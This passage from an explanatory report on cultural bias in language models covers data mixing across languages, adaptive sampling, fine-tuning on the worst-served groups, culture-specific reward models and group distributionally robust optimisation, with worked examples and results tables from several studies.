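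That is encouraging for missing knowledge, but it may not apply to the Western default. In the earlier example, where a question had two answers and nothing showed who was asking, the model's choice depended on each group's share of the text. Adding majority text would make the minority's answer less likely, even if the model had learned it.

Repeating a small corpus also repeats its errors. Chung and colleagues report that only 40% of the documents labelled as Marathi in mC4 were well-formed Marathi, and half were in other languages. When Foroutan and colleagues increased the number of languages from 25 to 400, the loss rose by up to 0.1 with temperature sampling but stayed stable with natural proportions. They attribute this result to such noise.

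Cleaning the data is an alternative to repeating it. *ÜberWeb* (2026), by the company DatologyAI, compared models with 3 billion parameters, each trained on English and one other language. Cleaning only the English text improved scores in the other language by an average of 3.9%, and cleaning both with methods designed for each language improved them by 16.9%. DatologyAI sells data curation. Its tests covered academic knowledge and reading comprehension, not local customs.

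### Whose data to collect next

Before paying for new data, a developer would want to know how much it would reduce each group's error. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, approximate the error on group $g$ as

$$\text{error}_g \approx \sigma_g^2\, n_g^{-p} + \tau_g^2\, n^{-q} + \delta_g$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples from the group and $n$ is the number from all groups together. The first term falls only with the group's own data and the second falls with everyone's. The floor, $\delta_g$, stays however much data the developer collects. To estimate the constants, the researchers trained models on subsets of different sizes and fitted the curve to the results.

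The group with the largest error is not necessarily the one that new data would help most. Suppose that $p$ is 0.5 and the second term is negligible. Group A has an error of 30% with a floor of 25%, and group B has an error of 20% with a floor of 5%. Doubling a group's own data removes 29% of its error above the floor, which takes A from 30% to 28.5% and B from 20% to 15.6%. A's high floor may be due to bad labels, or to questions whose answers nobody could predict.

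If the goal is the lowest average error across the population, the next example should come from the group for which $\gamma_g \sigma_g^2 / n_g^{\,p+1}$ is largest, where $\gamma_g$ is the group's share of the population. The second term of the formula doesn't affect this choice, because a new example adds one to $n$ whichever group it comes from. Collecting until the quantity is equal for all groups gives

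$$\frac{n_g}{n} = \frac{(\gamma_g\sigma_g^2)^{1/(p+1)}}{\sum_h (\gamma_h\sigma_h^2)^{1/(p+1)}}$$

When $\sigma_g$ is the same for every group, this is temperature sampling with an exponent of $1/(p+1)$, applied to shares of people instead of text. With $p = 1$ the exponent is 0.5, so groups that make up 90%, 9% and 1% of the population should supply 70%, 22% and 7% of the data. Even a developer who cares only about average performance should therefore over-represent small groups.

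The constants are hard to estimate. Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five datasets, including photographs, skin lesions and book reviews, but not to language models. For reviews of fantasy books, the fitted value of $p$ was 0.02. At that value, doubling the group's data shrinks the first term by only 1.4%, which makes the term hard to distinguish from the floor.

They also tested whether the formula could guide data collection. From a pilot sample of 2,500 history reviews and 2,500 fantasy reviews, they forecast which mix would minimise the larger of the two genres' errors, then drew a new training set with that mix. On average, this reduced the larger error compared with an even split or population proportions, and the overall error was no higher. But across ten pilot samples, the recommended share for one genre ranged from 0.02% to 4% for a new set of 5,000 reviews, and from 0.002%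 to 82% for a set of 40,000, so the forecast is of little use for planning a collection much larger than the pilot.

The formula also assumes that data from other groups never hurts, which was false for the skin images. Leaving out one large study raised a model's score on images from the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905, where 1 is perfect. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) also found cases in which changing a group's own share of the data made no difference to the model's performance on that group. These cases were predictable from how separable the groups were in the model's internal representations.

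For language models, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, fitted a more detailed formula to 774 training experiments. It lets some languages help more than others. The effective amount of data for a target language $t$ is

$$D_{\text{eff}} = S(D_t) + \sum_i w_i\, S(D_i) + w_{\text{other}}\, S(D_{\text{other}})$$

where $D_t$ is the number of tokens in that language, each $D_i$ is the number in one of the three languages that most often accompany it in training, and $D_{\text{other}}$ covers the rest. The function $S$ discounts repeats, and the weights $w$ measure how much other languages help. The model's loss falls towards a floor as $D_{\text{eff}}$ and the number of parameters grow. On language mixes left out of the fitting, the formula explained 82% of the variation in loss, compared with 66% when all other languages shared one weight.

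English was among the five most useful languages to train alongside for 19 of the 30 languages shown, and training on languages with the same script tended to improve results for each of them. Longpre and colleagues also estimate that, to serve four times as many languages equally well, a developer would need a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much training data in total. That is about 32% less data per language, because training on one language also improves results in others.

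### Letting the model's errors decide

Adaptive sampling avoids forecasts by measuring each group's loss during training and responding to it. Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues (2020), in *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness*, describe a simple version:

1. Measure the model's loss on a fixed sample from each group.
2. Draw a new example, or a small batch, from the group with the highest loss.
3. Adjust the model to reduce its loss on what was drawn.
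4. Repeat, and at the end average the parameters from all the rounds.

They prove that, after $T$ rounds, the expected worst-group loss is above the lowest achievable value by at most

$$\frac{WL}{\sqrt{T}} + 2R$$

where $W$ and $L$ are constants of the problem and $R$ is the possible error in measuring the groups' losses. Four times as many rounds halve the first term. They don't reduce the second, which depends mainly on how many examples the smallest group has. The proof requires a convex loss, meaning one shaped like a single bowl, and the losses of neural networks are not convex. The researchers did try the method on one small neural network, and it still improved the worst-served group.

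Sampling more from the group with the highest loss usually makes the model worse for the other groups. In two experiments with simpler models, on data about drug use and crime, the highest group loss fell over time while the others typically rose. If one group's loss stayed the highest however many examples the model saw, the model could end up training mostly on that group. To limit this, Abernethy and colleagues suggest drawing some examples from the whole population. They also warn that the method assumes accurate labels. If outsiders wrote the "Egyptian" answers, for example, adaptive sampling would teach the model their mistakes more thoroughly.

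When the groups are languages, even finding the worst-served one is difficult. Loss per token depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so Longpre and colleagues used a measure designed to be less sensitive to this. A language can also have a high loss because its available text is messy or varied, rather than because the model serves its speakers badly.

Always choosing the group that currently looks worst can fail too. Shekhar, Ghavamzadeh and Javidi (2021), in *Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification*, found that it can settle on a poor mix. This could happen if a group looks well served by chance early on and the method then stops sampling it. The remedy is to keep exploring. Nguyen, Gaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Online Language Adaptive Sampling for Better Distributed Cross-lingual Gains*, give each language $\ell$ the score

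$$\bar{r}_\ell + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n_\ell + 1}}$$

and draw languages with higher scores more often. Here $\bar{r}_\ell$ is the language's average loss so far, $t$ is the number of updates to the scores, $n_\ell$ is how often the method has drawn the language, and $c$ sets how much it explores. The second term is large for languages that the method has rarely drawn.

The method raised average scores only slightly compared with sampling 64 languages equally, by 0.67 points for XLM-R and 0.60 for Gemma 2 9B. It scored higher in 64% of the individual comparisons for XLM-R but only 51% for Gemma, which is hardly better than chance. For Gemma, a fixed selection of 40 diverse languages had a higher average than the method did. The training worked by pulling together a model's representations of translated sentences, and Han and colleagues found that a similar method made models slightly less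 likely to give local answers.

Adaptive sampling works best when new examples are available from the worst-served group, and its full guarantee assumes that every example drawn is new. If the group is a language with little text, the model will soon be training on the same documents again, and the problems caused by repetition will return. Distributionally robust optimisation uses similar measurements to change how much each group's loss counts.

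### Sampling people instead of text

In preference tuning, when a bias comes from who judges a model's answers, developers have to sample people rather than add more text. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, to talk to 21 language models and rate their answers. Participants first described their background, their values and how they thought an AI should behave. The researchers then asked each for six conversations, though some people did not keep to this number: two on any subject, two about something important to them and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant scored each answer from 1 to 100. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and links every rating to a profile of the person who gave it. Developers can therefore choose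 whose ratings to train on, which most preference datasets don't allow.

The researchers recruited participants in late 2023 through Prolific, a website where people do paid research tasks, and paid them £9 an hour. For Britain and the United States, they matched samples to census figures for age, ethnicity and gender. Prolific's workers are mostly in Europe and North America, so open recruitment for the rest of the world would have produced another lopsided sample. To avoid this, the researchers ran 33 separate country studies, set quotas so that each region of the world had similar numbers of participants, and balanced men and women where they could.

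The quotas only partly corrected the imbalance. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the sample "still skews White, Western and educated" and that it includes only English speakers. They also say that the two census-matched samples tilt the dataset towards countries that AI research already over-represents. Each of these samples needed at least 300 people, so together they account for at least 40% of participants and leave an average of no more than about 27 people for each of the other country studies. That is too few to estimate how opinion divides within a country.

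Recruiting more people in the same way would make those estimates more precise, but it wouldn't reach anyone who speaks no English or doesn't do paid tasks online. In Rolf and colleagues' terms, the error from missing these people is part of the floor. To reduce it, researchers would have to recruit in other languages and outside paid-task websites.

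## What happens when a model is trained on the groups it serves worst?

A developer can take a finished model, find the groups it serves worst and train it a little further on those groups alone, instead of adjusting the data mix throughout training. A thousand or so examples may be enough to change the model's answers. The risk is that the model gets worse for other groups, as usually happened with adaptive sampling.

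### Measuring how badly a model serves a group

In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) tried training on the worst-served groups, using survey answers. They tested three open-weight models, Google's Gemma 3 12B, Bielik 11B from the Polish group SpeakLeash, and Alibaba's Qwen3 4B, all far smaller than the strongest models of late 2026. The human answers came from World Values Survey interviews conducted between 2017 and 2022.

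The study used a single question, which asked respondents to rate the importance of God in their lives from 1 to 10. Each prompt described a persona with a particular country, sex, age group and level of education. China, Slovakia and the United States gave 72 possible personas, and the researchers dropped nine that matched fewer than ten people in the survey. Slovakia replaced Poland, which that wave of the survey did not cover. Each model answered 100 times for each of the 63 remaining personas.

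Every prompt named a country, so the study tests how well a model represents a specified group, not which country it defaults to when the prompt names none.

To compare a model's answers with people's, the researchers used the Wasserstein distance. It is the average number of steps along the scale that answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If $F_P(k)$ is the share of people who answered $k$ or lower and $F_Q(k)$ is the same share for the model, the normalised distance is

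$$\hat{W}_1(P,Q) = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{k=1}^{9}\left|F_P(k) - F_Q(k)\right|$$

The distance is the average move divided by nine, the longest possible move, so it falls between 0 and 1. Suppose half of a group answers 1, the other half answers 10, and the model always answers 5. Half of the model's answers would have to move down four steps and the other half up five, an average of 4.5 steps, so the distance is 0.5. Any other constant answer would give the same distance, because every point on the scale is an average of 4.5 steps from the two ends. To get closer, the model has to vary its answers as the group does.

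Durmus and colleagues' similarity score ignores the order of the options. If everyone in a group answered 10, a model that always answered 9 would score as badly as one that always answered 1. The Wasserstein distance treats the 9 as a small error.

Before any extra training, the average distances were:

| Model | Chinese personas | Slovak personas | American personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 11B | 0.173 | 0.249 | 0.288 |
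| Gemma 3 12B | 0.199 | 0.306 | 0.293 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.436 | 0.286 | 0.348 |

No model did best on its home country, or on Slovakia in Bielik's case. The low Chinese figures for Bielik and Gemma don't necessarily mean that they understand China well. About 52% of Chinese respondents answered 1, and a narrow peak is easier to match than the American answers, which cluster at 10 and, to a lesser extent, at 1. Qwen missed the peak because it mostly answered 7 or 8, even for Chinese personas. Czolgowski and Iyasele suspect that preference tuning is the cause, since human judges may prefer a respectful answer about God, but they did not test a base model.

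One of their descriptions must be wrong. They report that Gemma answered 7 for nearly every persona, regardless of country. The Chinese average is 2.8, so answering 7 every time would give a distance of at least 0.47, more than twice the figure in the table.

### Five groups gain and others lose

The researchers next picked each model's five worst-served personas. Some personas matched only a dozen or so people, so a large distance could be due to chance. The researchers therefore redrew each group's survey answers at random 1,000 times, calculated a 95% confidence interval for the distance, and ranked personas by the lower end of that interval. Bielik's worst five were all American, and Qwen's were all Chinese.

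They then trained Bielik and Qwen on how these groups had answered other survey questions, about subjects such as politics, the economy and family. They left out all questions about religion, so any improvement on the question about God would have to carry over from other subjects. Each example paired a question with the group's most common answer. Bielik had 1,180 examples and Qwen 1,003. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the model's original ones unchanged. Training took less than 14 minutes for Bielik and five for Qwen, on a single processor.

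Bielik improved on all five of its targets:

| Personas | Distance before | Distance after | Average change | Personas that improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five targeted American | 0.342 | 0.284 | −16.8% | 5 of 5 |
| Other American | 0.266 | 0.274 | +6.3% | 6 of 12 |
| Slovak | 0.249 | 0.217 | −10.4% | 20 of 23 |
| Chinese | 0.173 | 0.250 | +50.2% | 3 of 23 |

(The percentages average each persona's own change, so they differ a little from the change in the averages.)

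The training mostly moved the error from some groups to others. The worst result was for Chinese men over 65 with little education, whose distance rose from about 0.13 to 0.44. After training, the five personas Bielik served worst were all Chinese and aged 50 or over. Their average distance was 0.375, compared with 0.342 for the original worst five. Bielik also got worse overall, as the average distance across all 63 personas rose from 0.232 to 0.245.

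When the researchers tested all 58 untargeted personas together, they found no statistically significant change, because the Slovak gains cancelled part of the Chinese losses. The losses appeared only when they separated the results by country, so a developer who checked only the combined result could easily have missed them.

The experiment also shows that the worst-served groups aren't always outside the West. Bielik's answers understated how religious Americans are. For one target group, men aged 30 to 49 with medium education, it answered 5 about 90% of the time, while 37% of these men in the survey answered 10. Correcting this error made Bielik's answers for China less accurate, which is the opposite of what someone trying to reduce a Western default would want.

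### What did the extra training teach?

Czolgowski and Iyasele explain the redistribution as a general shift towards higher answers. Americans average 6.7 on the question and Slovaks 6.4, so the shift brought Bielik closer to both and further from the Chinese. Every training example was about the five American groups, so nothing in the data discouraged this.

The paper also concludes that Bielik learned something about American culture that carried over to religion. Two results make this doubtful. First, if Bielik had learned about Americans, the other American personas should have improved more than the Slovak ones, but only half of those American personas improved. Second, Qwen was trained on Chinese groups, most of whom consider God unimportant, yet its answers for Chinese personas also moved up the scale. Its distance grew by up to 24% for four of its five targets and barely changed for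 the fifth. It also grew for 16 of the 18 other Chinese personas, while 15 of the 17 American ones improved.

Both models gave higher answers for Chinese personas after training on opposite groups. The examples may simply have taught them a habit, such as choosing high numbers. To rule this out, the researchers could have trained a third copy of the model on the same questions with answers from randomly chosen groups.

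The researchers think Qwen failed because it has fewer parameters than Bielik and perhaps stronger preference tuning. But Qwen also had fewer training examples and a larger initial error, and the study can't separate these possible causes.

The choice of training answers was a weakness for both models, because a group's most common answer doesn't show how much its members disagree, and the test measures the whole spread of answers. A model that always gave the most common American answer to the question about God, which is 10, would be $(10 - 6.7)/9 = 0.37$ from Americans on average, slightly further than Bielik was from any of its targets before training. Drawing training answers in proportion to the group's real answers would avoid this mismatch.

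The exact percentages are unlikely to hold elsewhere, because they come from one question, one prompt wording, three countries and five targets per model. But Bielik's results got worse for 20 of the 23 Chinese personas, so the redistribution is not just a chance result in a few small groups.

### Training only on disagreements

A developer can also select examples within a group. In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026) reasoned that people everywhere share many preferences, such as for clear answers over garbled ones, and that an existing reward model has already learned these. They therefore looked for the preferences on which people in a country disagree with the model.

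The researchers trained a separate reward model on PRISM's ratings from each of seven countries (Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada). In one set of experiments, each country's model started as a copy of OpenAssistant's small reward model, and in another as a copy of the larger Tülu 3 8B. The original model, without further training, served as the "global" model.

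Each training example is a prompt $x$ with an answer that the participant preferred, $y_+$, and one that they rated lower, $y_-$. The global model gives the answers scores of $r_+$ and $r_-$. The method has three steps:

1. Convert the scores into the probability that the global model would prefer the participant's choice:

$$p = \frac{e^{r_+}}{e^{r_+} + e^{r_-}}$$

2. Keep the pair only if $p$ is below a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, only the disagreements remain. At 0.7, pairs on which the global model weakly agrees remain too.

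3. Give each remaining pair the weight

$$W = \min\left(e^{(r_+ - r_-)/\beta},\ 1\right)$$

where $\beta$ controls how quickly the weight falls as the disagreement grows. The country's model then trains to minimise the weighted average of $-\log \sigma(s_+ - s_-)$, where $s_+$ and $s_-$ are its own scores for the two answers and $\sigma$ is the function that turns a difference in scores into a probability.

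For example, a Canadian asked whether Nietzsche was wrong and preferred an answer that declined to judge. The global model scored that answer −0.89 and the other 0.51, so $p$ is about 0.20. With $\beta = 1$, the weight is $e^{-1.4}$, or about 0.25. A South African chose between two poems about family and preferred the one scored 1.18 to the one scored 1.46, which gives a weight of about 0.76. Training therefore relies mostly on examples where the person and the global model disagree only mildly.

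Oh and colleagues give less weight to pairs where a participant strongly disagrees with the global model, because the participant may have made a mistake. But the global model also makes mistakes. One older Canadian asked how to start learning Japanese and preferred an encouraging answer. The other answer was written as if by the person asking, and said they were 58 and had always wanted to learn a language. The global model strongly preferred this second answer. The filter keeps the pair as a distinctively Canadian preference, although people anywhere would probably make the same choice as the participant. The weighting then reduces the pair's influence almost to nothing.

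The researchers tested each model on people from the same country whose ratings they had kept out of training. The table shows how often the models picked the answer the person preferred, averaged over the seven countries. "Disagreements" are the test pairs on which the original OpenAssistant model was wrong, so it scores zero on them by definition.

| Training | OpenAssistant, all pairs | OpenAssistant, disagreements | Tülu 3 8B, all pairs |
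|---|---|---|---|
| None (global model) | 58.6% | 0% | 62.6% |
| All of the country's pairs, equal weights | 62.1% | 27.4% | 62.9% |
| Filtering only | 46.9% | 63.0% | 39.1% |
| Weighting only | 61.1% | 18.2% | 63.0% |
| Filtering and weighting | 62.7% | 40.6% | 61.4% |
| Filtering and weighting, tuned settings | 63.4% | 28.7% | 61.8% |

Filtering alone made the models worse than no extra training. This is probably because each model had misjudged every example that remained, and the simplest way to fit such examples is to reverse all its judgements. Reversing every judgement would have given an accuracy of 41.4% for OpenAssistant and 37.4% for Tülu 3, and the filtered models did not score far above this. On the pairs that the original OpenAssistant model had judged correctly, accuracy was about 36% after filtering, compared with about 87% after training on all the pairs.

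Much as with Bielik, training concentrated on one kind of error, and the data included nothing to preserve what the model already did well. In this case the losses were within each country, since people in Chile or Israel hold the shared preferences as well as the distinctive ones.

Combining the filter with the weights avoided the collapse, but the benefit over ordinary training was small. For OpenAssistant, it was 0.6 points with the standard settings and 1.3 with tuned ones. The researchers had only training and test sets, so they may have chosen the tuned settings by looking at test results, which would make those settings look better than they are. For Tülu 3, the stronger model, filtering and weighting did worse than no training.

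There is better evidence that the choice of examples matters. With the same weighting, keeping 58% of the pairs with the filter gave 63.7% accuracy for OpenAssistant, while keeping the same number at random gave 60.3%. The filter can therefore reduce the data needed, even if it adds little accuracy.

Oh and colleagues also tested the OpenAssistant models on GlobalOpinionQA, the dataset of survey questions from many countries. The test covered only Chile, Australia, Mexico and Canada, leaving out New Zealand and Israel because ordinary training had done better there on PRISM. Average similarity to people's answers rose from 83.0 to 89.7 out of 100, although Australia's score fell slightly.

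None of these tests measured how well one country's reward model did on people from another country, so they can't show whether a model that is better for Mexicans is worse for Canadians. This gap matters less if each country keeps its own reward model, but it would matter a lot if a developer used one of them to train a chatbot for everyone. The researchers did not train any chatbots with their reward models.

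### Choosing typical and distinctive examples

*CAReDiO* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2026) also looks for distinctive examples, but uses a language model to write them. Each example should be representative, meaning that people in the culture would widely accept it, and distinctive, meaning that it separates the culture from its neighbours. An example about a popular topic isn't distinctive if every country would answer in the same way, and one about a striking local custom isn't representative if few people care about it.

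To score how representative an answer is, a language model plays 21 different people: 15 ordinary members of the culture, three experts on it and three cross-cultural researchers. For each of them, the score for answer $y$ to question $x$ is

$$\log p(c \mid x, y) - \log p(c \mid x)$$

where $c$ is the target culture. If the question alone suggests the culture with a probability of 0.2, and adding the answer raises this to 0.8, the score is $\log 4$, or 2 with logarithms to base 2. The method averages the 21 scores. To measure distinctiveness, the model also writes answers for other cultures, and an embedding model checks whether the candidate is closer to the target culture's answer than to theirs. The highest-scoring answer survives, the model rewrites the question to make such answers more likely, and the process repeats.

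A model asked what a culture is like may answer with a stereotype, which could score well on both measures because all 21 simulated people might accept it and it would differ from the answers for other cultures. Yao and colleagues therefore showed the examples to people from the cultures, who rated them more accurate and more important than those in other datasets. Three people each from the United States, China, Japan and Poland also compared trained models' answers, and generally preferred those from models trained on the new examples.

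The main experiments used 1,000 examples for each of 15 cultures, although 200 were enough for clear gains. The table gives the average of five test scores, which cover cultural knowledge, survey answers and ratings of replies to questions from PRISM.

| Model | Untrained | Untrained, told to act as a member of the culture | Trained on the new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.2 | 59.4 | 62.5 |
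| Gemma 3 27B | 57.8 | 68.6 | 70.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.1 | 72.4 | 73.4 |

A prompt alone produced most of the improvement over the untrained model. Training added a further 3.1 points for Qwen, 1.4 for Gemma and 1.0 for GPT-4.1. On the easier version of the knowledge test, training raised Qwen's score only from 72.0% to 73.5%. This is unsurprising because the model wrote its own training examples in these experiments, and they could hardly contain facts it had never learned. The method is probably better at getting a model to use its knowledge of a culture than at filling gaps in that knowledge.

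Unlike the reward-model study, this one tested models on cultures they had not been trained on. Using GlobalOpinionQA, the researchers trained models for China, Japan or South Korea and tested each on all three countries. With the new examples, accuracy was on average 5.3 points higher for the model's own culture than for the other two. With CulturePark, an older dataset, the difference was 2.4 points.

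Yao and colleagues count the larger difference as a success, because a model for Japan should give Japanese answers. The difference would be a drawback if the same model also had to serve Koreans, so whether redistribution is a problem depends partly on how many groups have to share a model. The larger difference does not prove that training harmed the other cultures, since a model that improved only on its own culture would show the same gap.

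### Preferences from native speakers

In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) relied on people's judgements instead of a model's guesses about them. They collected 3,490 questions about culture in Chinese, Arabic and Japanese, some from existing datasets and some from native speakers who had lived abroad and drew on what surprised them there. Native speakers then rated answers to each question from 1 to 10 for how well they suited the culture. Most of the answers came from nine language models.

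The researchers trained the models with direct preference optimisation on 1,513 Chinese, 644 Arabic and 757 Japanese questions, pairing the highest-rated answer to each question with the lowest-rated. They then tested the models on 150 other questions per language. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 10 by comparing them with human-written ones, and its scores correlated with native speakers' ratings at 0.93.

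| Model | Chinese, before and after | Arabic, before and after | Japanese, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.49, 6.89 | 5.33, 5.84 | 5.09, 5.28 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.28, 7.61 | 4.61, 5.06 | 3.78, 3.97 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.78, 4.88 | 3.30, 3.86 | 2.63, 3.11 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.53, 3.61 | 2.11, 2.38 | 2.34, 2.35 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that models that start with more cultural knowledge benefit more. Mistral fits this, since it started with the lowest scores and gained little. But Llama, the second weakest, gained the most in all three languages. A safer conclusion is that preference tuning can't supply missing facts. Mistral's score on questions about specific Chinese foods, places and other things fell from 3.03 to 2.43.

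A comparison in Japanese supports this. A version of Llama 3.1 8B with further pretraining and instruction tuning in Japanese scored 5.69, compared with 2.63 for the original. Adding the native speakers' preferences raised this to 6.01. So the additional Japanese text and instructions raised the score about ten times as much as the preferences did.

Only part of the gain was cultural. The researchers also trained the models on UltraFeedback, a general set of preferences translated from English. This produced about three-quarters of the average gain from the native speakers' data in Arabic but only about a sixth in Chinese, so the cultural content mattered much more in Chinese. The form of the training also mattered, as Qwen's Chinese score fell from 7.29 to 5.40 when the researchers trained it to imitate good answers instead of learning from preferences.

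Only two Chinese, two Arabic and five Japanese speakers provided the main preference ratings, so two people represented the whole Arab world. Other native speakers who rated a sample mostly agreed with them, but the researchers had deliberately excluded highly controversial subjects, on which people within a culture disagree most.

Most of the tests covered the same three cultures as the training. The trained models usually did better on two other sets of cultural questions in these languages, though not on one of the Arabic sets. To test redistribution more directly, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B in Chinese and in Arabic on same-sized sets of pairs that were all about the native culture, all about foreign cultures, or half about each. Training only on foreign cultures lowered scores on questions about the native culture, much as training on Americans made Bielik worse at representing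 Chinese people.

The mixed training gave the best scores on the native culture, even though it contained only half as many native examples. A gain for one group therefore doesn't always require a loss for another. The result comes from a single model and needs repeating, but it suggests including Chinese and Slovak answers alongside the American ones in the Bielik experiment. Czolgowski and Iyasele propose going further by adding a penalty to the training loss whenever answers for untargeted groups get worse, but they have not tested this.

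## How does distributionally robust optimisation work?

Bielik's extra training improved its answers for the five groups it had served worst, but five other groups then became the worst served, and the procedure did not check for this. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) keeps measuring each group's loss during training and gives more weight to the groups whose losses are currently highest. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the idea to Herbert Scarf's 1958 work on how much stock a seller should order when they know the mean and variance of demand but not its full distribution.

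### From the average to the worst case

Average-loss training minimises the expected loss under a single distribution of examples, the one that produced the training text. DRO replaces this distribution with a set of them, $\mathcal{Q}$:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y)\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on one example. The maximum selects the distribution on which the current model does worst, and the minimum is over the model's parameters, so the solution is the model with the lowest worst-case loss.

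How DRO behaves depends on the set of distributions it considers. If the set contains only the training distribution, DRO is the same as average-loss training. If it contains every possible distribution, the worst one puts all its weight on the single example with the highest loss, which may be a garbled sentence.

Group DRO uses a set between these extremes. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, assume that the developer knows which of $m$ groups each training example comes from, and let $\mathcal{Q}$ contain every mixture of those groups. If a mixture gives group $g$ the weight $q_g$, the expected loss on it is $\sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$. A weighted average can't exceed its largest term, and it equals that term when all the weight is there. So

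$$\max_{q}\sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g\,L_g(\theta) = \max_{g}\, L_g(\theta)$$

where the weights $q_g$ are at least zero and add up to 1. A model with a low worst-group loss therefore has a low expected loss on any mix of these groups, including mixes that the developer never thought of. The groups' shares of the text, $\pi_g$, which determined their influence in average-loss training, do not appear in the objective at all. A country with 0.1% of the text counts as much as one with 90%.

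The developer needs the group labels only for training. At test time the model receives only the prompt, so it still produces one set of probabilities for a question that any group might have asked.

### The 95/5 example

In the earlier example, 95% of the training text comes from the majority and gives answer A, 5% comes from the minority and gives answer B, and nothing shows which group is asking. Losses in this section are in natural logarithms, to match the exponentials in the algorithm below, which makes them about 0.69 times the earlier figures in bits.

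Average-loss training gives A a probability $p$ of 0.95. The majority's loss is then 0.05, the minority's is 3.00 and the mean is 0.20. Group DRO minimises the larger of the two groups' losses, which are $-\ln p$ for the majority and $-\ln(1-p)$ for the minority. Lowering $p$ reduces the minority's loss and raises the majority's, so the best value is where the two are equal. This happens at $p = 0.5$, where both losses and the mean are 0.69.

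Suppose a system draws its answers according to these probabilities and its users divide 95 to 5, like the text. Minority users would get their own group's answer 50% of the time instead of 5%, but the share of all users who get their own group's answer would fall from 90.5% to 50%. Robust training has made the two answers equally likely, but it hasn't taught the model to tell which group a user belongs to.

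### The weight-update algorithm

Trying every possible model is out of the question, so the algorithm adjusts the weights and the model in turn. It starts with equal weights and repeats four steps:

1. Compute each group's mean loss, $L_g$, on a batch of examples.
2. Multiply each group's weight by $e^{\eta L_g}$, where $\eta$ is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
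4. Update the model by gradient descent on the weighted loss $\sum_g q_g L_g$.

To save computation, Sagawa and colleagues' version draws one group at random in each round, multiplies only that group's weight, and then renormalises the weights. It takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

In the 95/5 example, if both groups have a weight of 0.5 and the step size is 0.1, the update multiplies the minority's weight by $e^{0.1 \times 3.00} = 1.35$ and the majority's by $e^{0.1 \times 0.05} = 1.01$. After renormalising, the minority's weight is $1.35/(1.35+1.01)$, or about 0.57.

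If the model is a single adjustable number $z$, with $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, the gradient of the weighted loss is $p$ minus the majority's weight. Each round subtracts this gradient from $z$.

| Round | Minority's weight | Probability given to A | Majority's loss | Minority's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.09 | 2.51 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.23 | 1.57 |
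| 6 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| 13 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 1.08 | 0.41 |
| 30 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.65 |

By round 6 the model is almost at the robust solution, but the minority's weight is still 0.73, so the model overshoots. By round 13 the majority is the worse-served group, so its weight grows and the model drifts back towards 0.5.

Because of this overshooting, the mathematical guarantee applies to the average of the parameters from all the rounds rather than to the final ones. For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the expected gap between this averaged model's worst-group loss and the lowest achievable one shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds. The bound grows at least in proportion to the number of groups, so treating 100 countries as separate groups would weaken the guarantee.

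*Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond* (Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka, 2022) improves the bound by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{m}$, or about ten for 100 groups. Its algorithm draws a group with probability $q_g$ and makes an ordinary update, instead of drawing groups equally and multiplying the update by $q_g$. On average, both procedures change the model in the same direction, so the same weights can serve as multipliers on the loss or as sampling probabilities. Sampling with these weights is a gentler version of Abernethy and colleagues' adaptive sampling, which always draws from the group with the highest loss.

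### When the prompt shows who is asking

If the prompt names the group, average-loss training can drive both losses towards zero. Group DRO would reach the same solution, and its weights would then stop changing, because each update would multiply them by $e^0 = 1$. Group DRO can therefore make a difference only while the model is still learning, or if the model is too small to learn both answers.

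Many real prompts contain a clue without naming a country. Suppose a question includes a word that is three times as common in the minority's text as in the majority's. An ideal model trained on the natural proportions would still give A a probability of 19/22, or 86%. The same model trained with equal group weights, as in the robust solution, would give A only 25%. With equal weights, a word that is even slightly more common in the minority's text is enough to change the top answer, while with natural proportions it would have to be more than 19 times as common.

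This may be the most useful thing group DRO could do about the Western default, since even the language of a question is a clue. But the calculation assumes that the model makes full use of the clues it gets, and real models often don't, as in the case of GPT-4o's orange pumpkin.

### Could a developer just fix the weights?

In the 95/5 example, a developer could skip the algorithm and set both weights to 0.5. This works because the groups are mirror images of each other. Now suppose that the minority is itself divided, and 30% of its text gives answer A:

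| Training method | Probability given to A | Majority's loss | Minority's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.965 | 0.04 | 2.36 |
| Equal group weights | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Group DRO | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Group DRO on excess loss | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.96 |

Equal weights leave the minority worse off than the majority. To equalise the losses, group DRO has to raise the minority's weight to 0.71.

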